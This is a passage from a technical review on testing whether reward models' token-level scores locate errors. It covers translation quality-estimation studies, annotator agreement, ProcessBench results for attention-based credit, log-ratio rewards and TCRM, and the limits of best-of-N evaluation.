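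An omission has no wrong token to mark. Annotators in the shared task highlighted the untranslated words in the source, but this fails when a translation from Russian is missing "the", because Russian has no articles to highlight. In a chatbot's response, the tester could mark the token written where the missing content should have started, or the end-of-response marker if the answer stopped too soon, but this requires guessing where the content belonged. It is safer to count omissions separately and leave them out of the localization scores, while still checking which tokens were penalized for them. For example, Zhai and colleagues describe a tool call with correct arguments but a missing format tag, where uniform credit penalizes the arguments.

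### Within or across responses

The tester can calculate each measure within each response and average the results, or pool the tokens of all responses into one ranking. Pooling can give a high score to a method that recognizes bad responses without locating the errors in them. Suppose there are two 20-token responses. One has 2 wrong tokens, and uniform credit penalizes all 20 tokens equally. The other has no errors, and every token gets a positive score. Within the first response, AUC is 0.5 because all the tokens tie. In the pooled ranking, it is 0.76 because the wrong tokens score lower than every token of the good response.

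Response length can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detects hallucinated responses as well as more sophisticated methods do. McDermott and colleagues also show that when error rates differ greatly between groups, pooled average precision favours improvements in the group with more errors, which here would be the worst responses.

The main result should therefore be the AUC computed within each response and then averaged. This average excludes responses that are entirely right or entirely wrong, because AUC is undefined for them, so the tester also has to check how much a method penalizes error-free responses. Pooled results are still worth reporting because training combines updates from many responses. Confidence intervals for both should come from resampling whole responses, since tokens in the same response aren't independent.

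### Fixing choices on separate data

AUC and average precision need no threshold, but labeling each token or step as right or wrong does. If the tester picks the threshold that works best on the test data, the result will be too optimistic. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. For this benchmark, Nikulkov chose each model's scoring rule and threshold by the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with and without errors) on one subset of the problems, GSM8K, so the results on the other subsets are a fairer test than the GSM8K result.

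The same applies to the choice of network layer, which Fomicheva and colleagues made on development data before running the test. It also applies to the direction of the scores. Snel and Oh inverted a measure's AUC values when their average was below 0.5. That is reasonable for an uncertainty measure whose high values could indicate either errors or correct tokens, but a low token reward is meant to indicate an error. An AUC of 0.3 means that the method tends to penalize correct tokens more than wrong ones, and inverting it to 0.7 would hide that.

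## Comparing token scores with errors marked by people

The fullest tests of token scores against human error marks come from machine translation. Researchers took models trained only to score whole translations, divided each score among the words, and checked whether the words that lowered the score were the ones people had marked as wrong. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done the same for a reward model trained on preferences, so the translation results are the closest available evidence.

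### How a translation scorer resembles a reward model

A quality-estimation model takes a sentence and its machine translation and gives the translation one score. Like a reward model, it is a pretrained language model with a scoring layer on top, and it is trained on people's judgments of whole texts, without labels showing which words are wrong.

Most of the differences make translation the easier case. In the largest comparison, the translations average about 18 to 24 words, and annotators marked 12% to 21% of the words as wrong. In the financial answers that Li and colleagues studied, the median was about 2%. The source sentence also contains nearly everything needed to find the errors, whereas a chatbot's mistake may contradict facts that aren't in the prompt. A translation's rating depends mainly on its errors, but people may prefer a chatbot's response for its tone or length.

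The models also process text differently. The translation scorers process it in both directions, so their hidden state for a word can reflect the words after it. Most reward models process text from left to right.

The translation studies tested attention, gradients and word removal, which are related to ABC, gradient attribution, and SHAP and LIME, respectively. They did not test incremental scoring or the log-ratio reward.

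### Results on translations

In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva and colleagues explained scorers trained on ratings from 0 to 100. They had 1,000 test translations for each of three language pairs. Professional translators had corrected these translations, and every word they changed counted as an error. The study compared four ways of splitting the score:

- Attention, averaged over the attention heads of one layer.
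- Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one.
- The information bottleneck, which adds as much noise as possible to the hidden states without disturbing the score. Words that tolerate little noise count as important.
- LIME, which works on the words themselves.

The first three methods work on hidden states, and layers 9 to 11 gave the best results. A word is usually wrong only in its context, and the model needs several layers to combine the word with that context. One translation from Estonian changed the name "Pille" to "Pilate", and both "Pilate" and "Pille" in the source sentence received high attributions. A method that redistributes the score only among response tokens cannot assign the prompt its share.

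The Eval4NLP shared task, a competition between research teams, had better labels than those taken automatically from corrections. Its organizers, Fomicheva and colleagues, had three or four people per language pair rate translations and highlight the words that explained their ratings. A word counted as wrong if a majority highlighted it. One translation from Romanian read "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The corrected version had a different word order, so the automatic labels marked every word as an error. All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", and two of them highlighted "Austria" and "in".

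Of the teams that used no word labels, IST-Unbabel did best overall. It used attention weights, each scaled by the length of the vector that the model passes on from that word. The team also entered a version trained on word labels. For the first study, the table shows the method with the highest AUC for each language pair.

| Language pair | Error labels | AUC: explained scorer | AUC: random | AUC: trained on word labels | Average precision: explained scorer | Average precision: random | Average precision: trained on word labels |
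|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | Corrected words | 0.76 (attention) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Estonian–English | Corrected words | 0.64 (gradients) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Nepali–English | Corrected words | 0.69 (attention) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Romanian–English | Highlighted words | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Estonian–English | Highlighted words | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
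| Russian–German | Highlighted words | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| German–Chinese | Highlighted words | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Every explained scorer in the table beats chance. In the first study, attention closed 75% of the gap in average precision between chance and the word-trained system for Romanian, and gradients closed 45% for Estonian. In the shared task, IST-Unbabel closed 89% for Romanian and 78% for Estonian. Both the models and the labels differed from those in the first study, so it's unclear which explains the higher percentages.

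For German–Chinese, the explained scorer had a higher average precision than the word-trained version. But neither that pair nor Russian–German had training ratings, so the word-trained version was a weak baseline. Another team, NICT-Kyoto, made artificial word labels by comparing machine translations with human ones. Its system reached an average precision of 0.68 for German–Chinese and 0.83 for Russian–German.

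IST-Unbabel located errors best where its scorer was most accurate. Its predicted ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for Romanian, 0.82 for Estonian, 0.64 for Russian–German and 0.33 for German–Chinese, and its AUC fell in the same order. The German–Chinese data also had many good translations and relatively low agreement between annotators, which may explain part of the drop.

However, a scorer can rate whole responses accurately and still yield poor token scores. The organizers applied LIME to a Romanian scorer whose ratings also correlated with people's at 0.90, but LIME's AUC was only 0.63, compared with IST-Unbabel's 0.88. For Russian–German, LIME's AUC was 0.40, worse than random. The two Romanian scorers were different models, but they were equally accurate overall, so the gap probably comes from how each method split the score among tokens. If a reward model's token scores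 match human marks poorly, the splitting method may also be the cause.

### What this suggests about particular methods

Attention did well in both studies, which is encouraging for ABC. But Fomicheva and colleagues used separate data to choose the layer, and IST-Unbabel scaled the attention weights. ABC uses the last layer's raw weights without any selection, so it could do worse.

Results are less encouraging for gradients taken at the input. One team in the shared task combined several gradient methods and reached an AUC of only 0.68 for Romanian. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest the score was low because the team took gradients at the embedding layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet reflect its context. Wu and colleagues also take gradients at the input embeddings. Their reward model and formula are different, so their method may not have the same weakness, but their token scores need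 to be tested before anyone can assume they locate errors.

LIME and SHAP were close to chance in several of these tests, perhaps because a translation with words missing is itself a bad translation.

All of these figures leave out error-free translations. Fomicheva and colleagues separately examined translations with high predicted scores. In the later layers, the highest attributions went to common words in these translations, but to rare words in translations with low predicted scores. A high attribution therefore suggests an error only if the scorer also gives the translation a low score.

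The paper also compares scorers trained on ratings with scorers trained to predict the share of words that translators changed. It states that training on ratings gave more accurate explanations for both Romanian and Estonian, but its figures support this only for Romanian. For Estonian, attention had an AUC of 0.63 when the scorer was trained on ratings and 0.69 when it was trained on the share of changed words.

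### Expert marks and more serious errors

*The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) used error spans that experts had marked in about 47,000 translations from three language pairs. It explained the outputs of two widely used scorers, COMET and UniTE, which can compare a translation with a human reference. A reward model normally has no reference answer, so its closest match is the version of UniTE that uses the source sentence without a reference.

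For that version, the size of the gradient at the word embeddings had an average AUC of 0.576, attention from the five best heads 0.620, and attention multiplied by gradients 0.660. Recall at K was 0.221, 0.254 and 0.294, in the same order. With the reference as an added input to UniTE, the best method reached an AUC of 0.693 and a recall at K of 0.351. The chance level for AUC is 0.5, but the study has no random baseline for recall and no word-trained system, so it's hard to say how good the recall figures are. They are lower than in the shared task, probably in part because most of the translations were good and most of the errors minor.

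A comparison by Rei and colleagues shows why agreement with human marks is not evidence of faithfulness. The best method for COMET measured how closely each translated word's embedding matched that of some word in the reference, without using COMET's score, and had an AUC of 0.679. When they applied the same method to COMET's underlying language model before it had been trained to score translations, the AUC was 0.664. Nearly all of the agreement was there before any training on human ratings, so it can't show that COMET's score depends on the errors.

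COMET gave one German translation a low score, but the method highlighted different words from those the expert had marked as an error. Rei and colleagues think the highlighted words explain COMET's score, even though the expert would dispute that score. They didn't test this by editing the highlighted words.

To test how the methods handle serious errors, Rei and colleagues planted errors in about 2,600 correct Chinese–English translations. The errors were wrong names, reversed meanings, wrong numbers and inserted passages with no basis in the source. Recall at K was up to nearly 30% higher than on the expert-marked errors. The inserted passages were the easiest to find, while COMET's explanations had trouble with names, numbers and reversed meanings. They hypothesize that this is because COMET encodes the translation and the reference separately, which can make two different numbers look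 alike.

Length may also have raised recall on the inserted passages. An insertion can add many wrong words, while a changed number adds only one, so the recall expected by chance is higher for insertions. The size of this effect is unknown without a chance level for each type of error.

### Scoring corrections instead of words

Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction*, split a score over corrections rather than words. They took the changes that an automatic grammar corrector had made to a learner's sentence and calculated a Shapley value for each one. A positive value means that the change raised the score. Applying any subset of the changes gives an ordinary sentence, so the scorer is never run on text with blanks in it.

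The sign of the value agreed with whether the change was right in about 70% of cases. Agreement was higher for changes with larger values, so the size of a value was informative too.

But the 70% is hard to interpret. The labels came from reference corrections that people had written, and nobody judged the changes directly. Where there were several references, Goto and colleagues used the one that agreed best with the Shapley values, which makes the result too favourable. The study also doesn't report how often a simple rule, such as calling every change correct, would agree with the labels. On one dataset, Shapley values did worse than testing each change alone for one scorer, and worse than removing each change from the finished sentence for another.

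In one of the paper's examples, an accurate split of the score revealed a bad scorer. A corrector had made six changes to a sentence, including "u" to "you". The scorer penalized that obvious improvement with a Shapley value of −0.361, which almost cancelled the total of 0.366 from four of the other changes.

### How far annotators agree with each other

Part of any disagreement between token scores and human marks comes from the marks themselves. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had two crowdworkers mark the errors in each of 496 pairs made up of a hotel description and a language model's short summary of it. They measured agreement by treating one person's marks as the truth and calculating the other's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

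| What had to match | Shorter descriptions | Longer descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Span and error type | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Span only | 0.28 | 0.34 |

These figures are probably lower than careful annotators would reach. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and in-house experts who checked a sample of the marks found no error in slightly over half of them. Many workers seem to have marked statements that they couldn't find in the description.

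Professionals also disagree, especially about how much to mark. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a protocol in which annotators mark each error as minor or major and then rate the translation. Two groups used it on the same English–German translations, and one marked 0.45 errors per passage while the other marked 1.00. The difference was larger with an older, more detailed protocol, at 0.53 and 3.37. When annotators repeated the older protocol two months later, only about 29% of the error marks overlapped at all with their own earlier marks.

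Kocmi and colleagues also replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing phrases such as "the meeting squirrels tense". Annotators marked the nonsense only 56% of the time with the new protocol and 76% with the old one. With the new protocol, they still rated the original above the damaged version 86% of the time, so they must often have noticed a problem without marking it. A method that penalizes an unmarked word may therefore have found a real error.

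Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) checked this more directly in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. They hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task to mark errors in texts written from data such as weather forecasts, then judged 108 of the marks. Only 45.3% were fully correct. Another 17 marks were on real problems but had the wrong category. Of the marks made by language models, 49.5% were correct, but this figure also covers a second task, finding propaganda techniques. Only 51% of the characters in the correct model marks were also in human marks, even ignoring the category, so the crowdworkers had missed many real problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

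Very short marks can be especially unreliable. According to *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), most marks shorter than five words for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence carried little information or came from overly strict annotators.

Agreement is much better on the narrower question of which token is the first where a response goes wrong. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked four language models to find this token in failed responses to tasks that included mathematics, coding and following instructions. The models agreed to within three tokens in more than 86% of cases. When at least two models agreed, people checked the answer and approved it more than 86% of the time. This approval rate isn't comparable with agreement between two people working independently, because people may accept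 a plausible suggestion that they wouldn't have made themselves.

Disagreement between annotators can also be useful. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest using the share who marked a word as a sign of how serious the error is. In the Serbian example, "withdrawal" would get 1, "Austria" 0.67 and "August" 0.33. A tester could then check whether the heaviest penalties fall on the words that every annotator marked.

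### Why the first wrong token stands out

Even when annotators agree on a span, its tokens aren't equally easy to detect. Snel and Oh found that the first token of a hallucinated span in RAGTruth was easier to detect than the later ones. They computed their measures from the output probabilities of the model that wrote each response, for four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families.

The best measure was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Many continuations are possible at the start of an invented name, but once the first piece is there, the rest is predictable, so the later tokens look as certain as correct text. Snel and Oh compared the hallucinated tokens with correct ones at similar positions to check that this pattern wasn't a general effect of position. The detectability of the first token varied a lot within individual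 responses, so the average of about 0.8 doesn't mean that entropy is reliable for every response.

Token weights used in training can show the same pattern. *GAW-PO* (2026), a method for learning from preference pairs, gives each token of a rejected response its own weight. In one example, the tokens that introduce a made-up item get high weights, while those that complete it get low ones. In another, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. These examples come from three hand-picked responses, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

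A method that penalizes only the first token of each error would find every error but have low recall when measured against the full error spans. It might still be the better training signal, because the model could most easily have written something else at the first token. But the RAGTruth result concerns the uncertainty of the model that wrote the response, and it doesn't show that a reward model's score also changes most at the first token.

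### The missing test on reward models

The evidence for token rewards from preference data is mostly anecdotal. *TLCR* (2024) trains a separate model to score each token, rather than splitting the score of an ordinary reward model. It shows examples in which the separate model gives negative values to "08" in a wrong date, to "Elon Musk" in a false statement and to the misspelling "samoosa". The examples are plausible, but without a count over a full test set they can't show how often the model gives negative values to correct words.

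The accuracy of a detector trained to find errors also doesn't show whether a reward model trained only on preferences has learned where errors are. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a detector and suggests that it could supply token-level rewards.

Suitable data for the missing test may already exist. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) read two responses to the same question, marked which passages they liked and which they disliked, and then said which response they preferred. A researcher could train a reward model on the preferences alone, split its scores over the tokens, and compare the penalties with the disliked passages in responses the model hadn't seen. People can dislike an accurate passage, so the researcher would first have to separate factual errors from matters of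 taste.

Good agreement in such a test would not show whether the scores correctly assign credit for the outcome. *RREDCoT* (2026), a redistribution method for reasoning models, assigned credit that closely matched estimates from sampling new continuations. Standard attribution methods, the kind that did well on translations, captured different aspects of the reasoning.

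## Comparing token scores with the first wrong step in a solution

A coarser version of the missing test exists in mathematics, with labels for reasoning steps instead of words. *ProcessBench* contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions in which experts looked for the earliest wrong step. On average, attention-based credit (ABC) and the log-ratio reward both do better than guessing on this benchmark. Models trained on step labels do far better than either, and the gap is wider on hard problems than on easy ones.

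### What the benchmark asks

Twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. The problems range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition mathematics (MATH) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Models lay out their work differently, so another model redivided each solution into steps of comparable size.

Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, with access to a reference solution. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth person joined, and a solution stayed in the benchmark only if three people gave the same answer. This removed about 30% of the solutions. The labels stop at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps, like "6 pm" in the train example, are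 correct.

The model under test must either name the first wrong step or accept the whole solution. Let $a$ be the fraction of wrong solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and $b$ the fraction of correct solutions that it accepts. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which is low if either accuracy is low. One small Qwen model accepted every correct GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the errors in the wrong ones, so its F1 was 26.8 out of 100.

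A solution counts as correct only if every step is right, so some solutions with the right final answer count as wrong. A wrong step appears in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right final answers and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. In Omni-MATH, these solutions make up 259 of the 759 that count as wrong. Any reward model trained on final answers is at a disadvantage here, because its training data label such solutions as good.

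### From token rewards to a verdict on each step

A token-level method produces numbers rather than a verdict, so the tester has to convert them. Nikulkov did it as follows:

1. Add up the token rewards from the start of the solution to the end of each step. If $e_k$ is the last token of step $k$, the running total is $C_k=\sum_{t\le e_k}r_t$.
2. Subtract the previous running total to get the step's own contribution, $d_k=C_k-C_{k-1}$.
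3. Name the first step whose $d_k$ falls below a threshold. If no step does, accept the solution.

With plain subtraction, $d_k$ is the sum of the token rewards within the step. Nikulkov also tried applying the logistic function $\sigma$ to the running totals before subtracting or dividing them. A fall in the total then has a larger effect when the total is near zero. A fall from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers $\sigma$ by 0.24, while a fall from 5 to 4 lowers it by 0.01.

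Nikulkov tuned the rule and threshold for each method on GSM8K. A threshold tuned on easy problems can lower F1 on the harder collections by a few points. When *ProcessBench* gave two process reward models (PRMs) the best threshold for each collection, F1 on the three harder ones rose by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Other papers tune thresholds on different data. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, uses MATH. Small differences in scores between papers therefore mean little.

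The plain rule works poorly for ABC because attention weights can't be negative, so every $d_k$ has the same sign as the score of the whole solution. The step that looks worst is therefore the one with the least attention when that score is positive, and the one with the most attention when it is negative.

### What guessing would score

Suppose a guesser accepts a solution with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of its $n$ steps at random. Its accuracy is $p$ on correct solutions and $(1-p)/n$ on wrong ones. The best choice of $p$ gives

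$$F_1=\frac{2}{(1+\sqrt n)^2}.$$

Wrong solutions average 5.3 steps in GSM8K, 6.8 in MATH, 8.9 in OlympiadBench and 8.6 in Omni-MATH. Guessing the first wrong step would therefore score about 18, 15, 13 and 13, or 15 on average. These figures are rough because they use the average number of steps for every solution.

Errors tend to come early, so a guesser that knows their usual position can do better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing from position alone can reach an accuracy of at most 19.3% on wrong solutions in GSM8K, 18.9% in MATH and 22.5% in Omni-MATH. Replacing $1/n$ with these accuracies in the formula gives F1 scores of 19, 18 and 21.

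### Results for attention, log-ratios and TCRM

Nikulkov's own method, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), trains the reward model so that its score at every token predicts its final score. Training adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss for each response of $T$ tokens:

$$a_1\sum_{t<T}\big(r(x,y_{\le t})-\mathrm{sg}[r(x,y)]\big)^2+a_2\sum_{t\le T}\big(r(x,y_{\le t-1})-\mathrm{sg}[r(x,y_{\le t})]\big)^2.$$

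The first penalty pulls each intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the next. Here sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the bracketed score as fixed, so only the earlier score changes. Nikulkov proves that the expected final score minimizes the first penalty, and also the second if the scores are fitted one at a time from last to first. These penalties are the two standard ways of training a value function.

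At the same strong setting of the first penalty, final-score accuracy was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. These figures, from the paper itself, contradict its claim that accuracy falls faster without the stop-gradient.

The main TCRM model was trained on mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. The log-ratio models used the same underlying data, and all these models started from Llama 3.1 8B.

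| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (estimate) | 18 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| ABC | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| Log-ratio reward | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Log-ratio model without the reference | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| TCRM, mathematical data | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| TCRM, general preference data | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |
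| 72-billion-parameter PRM, step labels | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

ABC scored lowest of the methods that used mathematical data. On Omni-MATH it scored 15.1, below the 21 that guessing from position alone could reach. Nikulkov applied ABC only to the mathematical TCRM model, so an ordinary reward model might give a different result. But using that model allows a clean comparison, because the ABC row and the main TCRM row come from the same network with the same final scores. Reading the intermediate scores instead of the attention weights raised F1 from 24.7 to 44.9, so at least for this model, attention failed to recover much of the information about errors that the network contained.

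TCRM's lead of 1.7 points over the log-ratio reward is small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Without GSM8K, which Nikulkov used to choose the thresholds, TCRM averages 36.9, the full log-ratio 33.6, and the log-ratio without the reference model 37.8. This last version relies on the trained model's token probabilities, so it is close to the rarity baseline. It beat the full log-ratio by 6 and 10 points on the two olympiad-level collections, so the comparison with the reference model seems to have made errors harder to find there.

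The log-ratio result also varies a lot between papers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports an average F1 of 23.8 for a log-ratio model when it scores everything up to the end of each step, and 25.4 when it scores the tokens of each step separately. Differences in models, training data and thresholds could all contribute to the gap between these scores and 43.2.

TCRM's score depends heavily on its training data. A TCRM model trained on general preference pairs scored only 23.7, even though it used the same two penalties. Of the models tested, this one is the most similar to the reward models that most chatbot training uses, and its score is not far above guessing.

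The published F1 scores for these methods depend on both noticing that a solution is wrong and finding the first wrong step. The paper doesn't report separate accuracies for the two, so it isn't clear which ability ABC lacks. A tester could separate them by taking only the wrong solutions, picking the step with the lowest $d_k$ in each, and comparing the accuracy with the position-only figures of 19% to 23%. This test also needs no threshold.

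### How this compares with the best results of 2026

Newer models have outscored TCRM without using step labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also did without answer checks, training a 14-billion-parameter model on a language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. The trained model's F1 scores average 48.4 over the four collections.

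Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached 56.2 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* with a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes. But they used training data that a language model had filtered to remove solutions whose reasoning didn't match their outcome label, which probably added some information about the steps. Adding a modest set of human step labels raised the score to 65.8. Both papers used newer base models than Llama 3.1 8B, which may explain part of their lead.

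*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model, one of the highest among PRMs from 2026. The model writes an analysis of each step before judging it, and it can see the steps that follow. Withholding those later steps lowered a 4-billion-parameter version's score from 72.3 to 56.3, though some of that drop may have occurred because the model had learned to use them. Incremental scoring, TCRM and the log-ratio reward have to judge a step using only the text up to that point.

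Higher scores than these are possible. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on the benchmark with just a prompt to find the first error, and the frontier models of late 2026 probably do better.

### How far judges agree on the wrong step

Some disagreement with the labels is unavoidable because even careful annotators often choose different steps as the first wrong one. In *ProcessBench*, the first three annotators all agreed on 67% of the wrong GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the wrong Omni-MATH ones. The true rates are lower, since these figures leave out solutions on which no three people agreed. The first three annotators agreed more often on correct solutions, with all three marking 80% to 96% of them as correct.

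Strong language models disagree about as often. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini to find the first wrong step in failed solutions by open-weight models. All three named the same step in 51% of cases, and their answers were within one step of each other in 74% and within two in 85%. These solutions were already divided into steps. When the models had to quote the wrong passage from ordinary running text, agreement was only 58%, even with a tolerance of 10% of the solution's length. These numbers measure agreement between models, which could all make the same mistake.

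Near misses are therefore common, and F1 counts them as wrong. It would help to also report the share of errors that a method locates to within one step. But disputed labels can't explain most of the gap between 44.9 and 78.3, because o1-mini identified the exact step in 75% to 89% of the wrong solutions.

### Half-finished responses and incremental scoring

Nikulkov also found that standard reward models are close to chance at picking the better of two half-finished responses. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for complete responses. The models were trained on about 80,000 general preference pairs, with a tenth held back for testing.

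The first halves did contain useful information, since the TCRM model with 32 billion parameters scored 88.9% on them, compared with 60.1% for the standard model of the same size. The two models had nearly identical accuracy on full responses. The gain varied between models, and the TCRM model with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 57.6% on half responses. The log-ratio models scored 74% to 80% on half responses but were worse than the standard models on full ones. In a separate comparison of three preference datasets, TCRM's accuracy on half responses also varied with the data, from 66% to 85% when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset.

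The near-chance results are a serious problem for RED's incremental scoring, which subtracts each intermediate score from the next. For the standard Llama reward model, the root-mean-square change in score from one token to the next was about 3.0 points, and the root-mean-square distance between an intermediate score and the final one was 3.7. A single token typically moved the score by almost as much as the intermediate score differed from the final score, so most of the changes must have been noise. In the TCRM version, the change per token was about 0.24 points.

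Nikulkov didn't run incremental scoring with an ordinary reward model on ProcessBench, so its F1 there is unknown, though the results on half responses suggest that it would be low. TCRM would supply the intermediate scores that incremental scoring needs, but it requires training the reward model differently, and RED's appeal is that it works with an existing one. Nikulkov also warns that single-token rewards may be too noisy even with TCRM, and suggests adding them up over sentences or steps.

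The paper illustrates the difference with a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The response is "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. The standard model's score fluctuates throughout. The TCRM score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as the remaining numbers are correct. In another response, which lists eleven numbers, the TCRM score falls when the list goes past the tenth number.

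A second example shows that a drop in score doesn't always mark an error. When asked for the capital of Italy, a model answers "Rome" and correctly adds that it is also known as The Eternal City. The TCRM score falls when this remark begins and recovers only partly by the end, so incremental scoring would penalize some accurate words. A model can reasonably lower its forecast when a new clause might introduce a mistake, or when the reward model gives higher scores to short answers. These few selected examples don't show how often either pattern occurs.

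The TCRM scores also aren't exact forecasts. Their remaining errors correlate with the scores, so the model isn't using all the information in the text. The score also often jumps at the end-of-response marker, because until then the response could still have added something right or wrong. Incremental scoring would assign that jump to the marker.

### A PPO comparison that ended level

Nikulkov also trained two policies with PPO. For the first, a standard reward model scored each complete response, and PPO trained a separate value function. For the second, TCRM scored each complete response and, with a small trainable add-on, also served as the value function. Gemini 3 Pro compared the two policies' answers to 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. It preferred the TCRM policy's answer in 33.7% of cases and the standard policy's in 34.3%. It judged 9.2% to be ties, and its verdict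 changed with the order in the remaining 22.8%.

The method cut peak GPU memory by 27%. The version that Gemini judged, which included the add-on, took 2% longer per training step than ordinary PPO. The paper also reports a 19% cut in time per step, but for a version without the add-on.

This comparison couldn't have shown much about token-level credit. Both policies received their reward at the last token only, and with the settings Nikulkov used, the advantage of token $t$ is

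$$A_t=r(x,y)-V_t,$$

where $V_t$ is the value function's prediction just before the token. Subtracting such a prediction makes the updates less noisy but leaves their average direction unchanged. A more accurate value function could therefore make training steadier, but it would not move the blame onto the wrong tokens.

### Why best-of-N scores can hide poor step judgments

Papers on PRMs often report a best-of-N score instead of checking the steps. The tester samples N solutions to each problem, picks the one the PRM rates highest, and counts how often that solution has the right answer. *ProcessBench* argues that this doesn't examine the step judgments closely and that the result depends heavily on the model that wrote the solutions.

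Gadetsky and colleagues had several PRMs choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and averaged the accuracy over three sets of problems. The PRMs all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect chooser would have scored 69.1%. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 60.0% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 60.6%, although their average F1 scores on ProcessBench are 26.6 and 73.5, respectively.

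One reason is how the PRM's step scores become a single score for the solution. Gadetsky and colleagues use only the last step's score, so the earlier scores don't affect which solution is chosen. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues multiply the step scores together, but the product can still depend almost entirely on the final step. If a PRM scores every step near 1 except a final step with a wrong answer, which it scores low, the product is low for solutions with wrong answers and near 1 for the rest. The PRM then chooses well without detecting any earlier mistakes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that several PRMs give their lowest score to the final step in a large share of responses.

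Changing the generator can widen the range of best-of-8 accuracies without making them reflect how well the PRMs locate errors. With solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report accuracies from 43.1% to 51.0%. ReasonEval-7B has the lowest accuracy and an F1 of 41.0 on ProcessBench, while RLHFlow's model has a slightly higher accuracy (44.3%) but an F1 of only 26.6.

The clearest evidence that best-of-N accuracy can barely change while a model gets worse at finding errors comes from changing the training labels of a single model. When Gan and colleagues left out the step labels and trained on outcomes alone, best-of-N accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, from 74.4% to 74.2%, but F1 on ProcessBench fell by 9.6 points.

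Search uses the PRM's scores to decide which unfinished solutions to continue, but it doesn't test error localization directly. It favours prefixes that are likely to lead to a correct answer, which is closer to outcome credit. In the same experiments, a version trained only on step labels was slightly better at finding errors than the one trained only on outcomes (58.3 against 56.2), but much worse at guiding search (59.7% against 69.5%).

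## Planting errors whose location is known

Having people mark errors is expensive, and annotators often disagree. A tester can avoid both problems by inserting a mistake into a correct response, because the tester then knows exactly where the error is. The tester can also compare the token scores with those of the original response, and any difference must come from the edit.

### The procedure

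1. Start with a response that a careful reader has confirmed to be correct.
2. Make one fact, number or step wrong, leave everything else alone, and save the character positions of the change.
3. Score both versions with the reward model. If the score doesn't fall, count the pair as an error that the reward model missed.
4. Calculate the token rewards for both versions and line up the unchanged tokens.
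5. Check that the penalty on the edited span rises and that the other penalties change little.

One number can summarize the last step. Let $\Delta_E$ be the change in the total penalty on the edited span $E$, and $\Delta_t$ the change for an unedited token $t$. If $\Delta_E$ is positive, the share of the change that falls on the error is

$$L=\frac{\Delta_E}{\Delta_E+\sum_{t\notin E}|\Delta_t|}.$$

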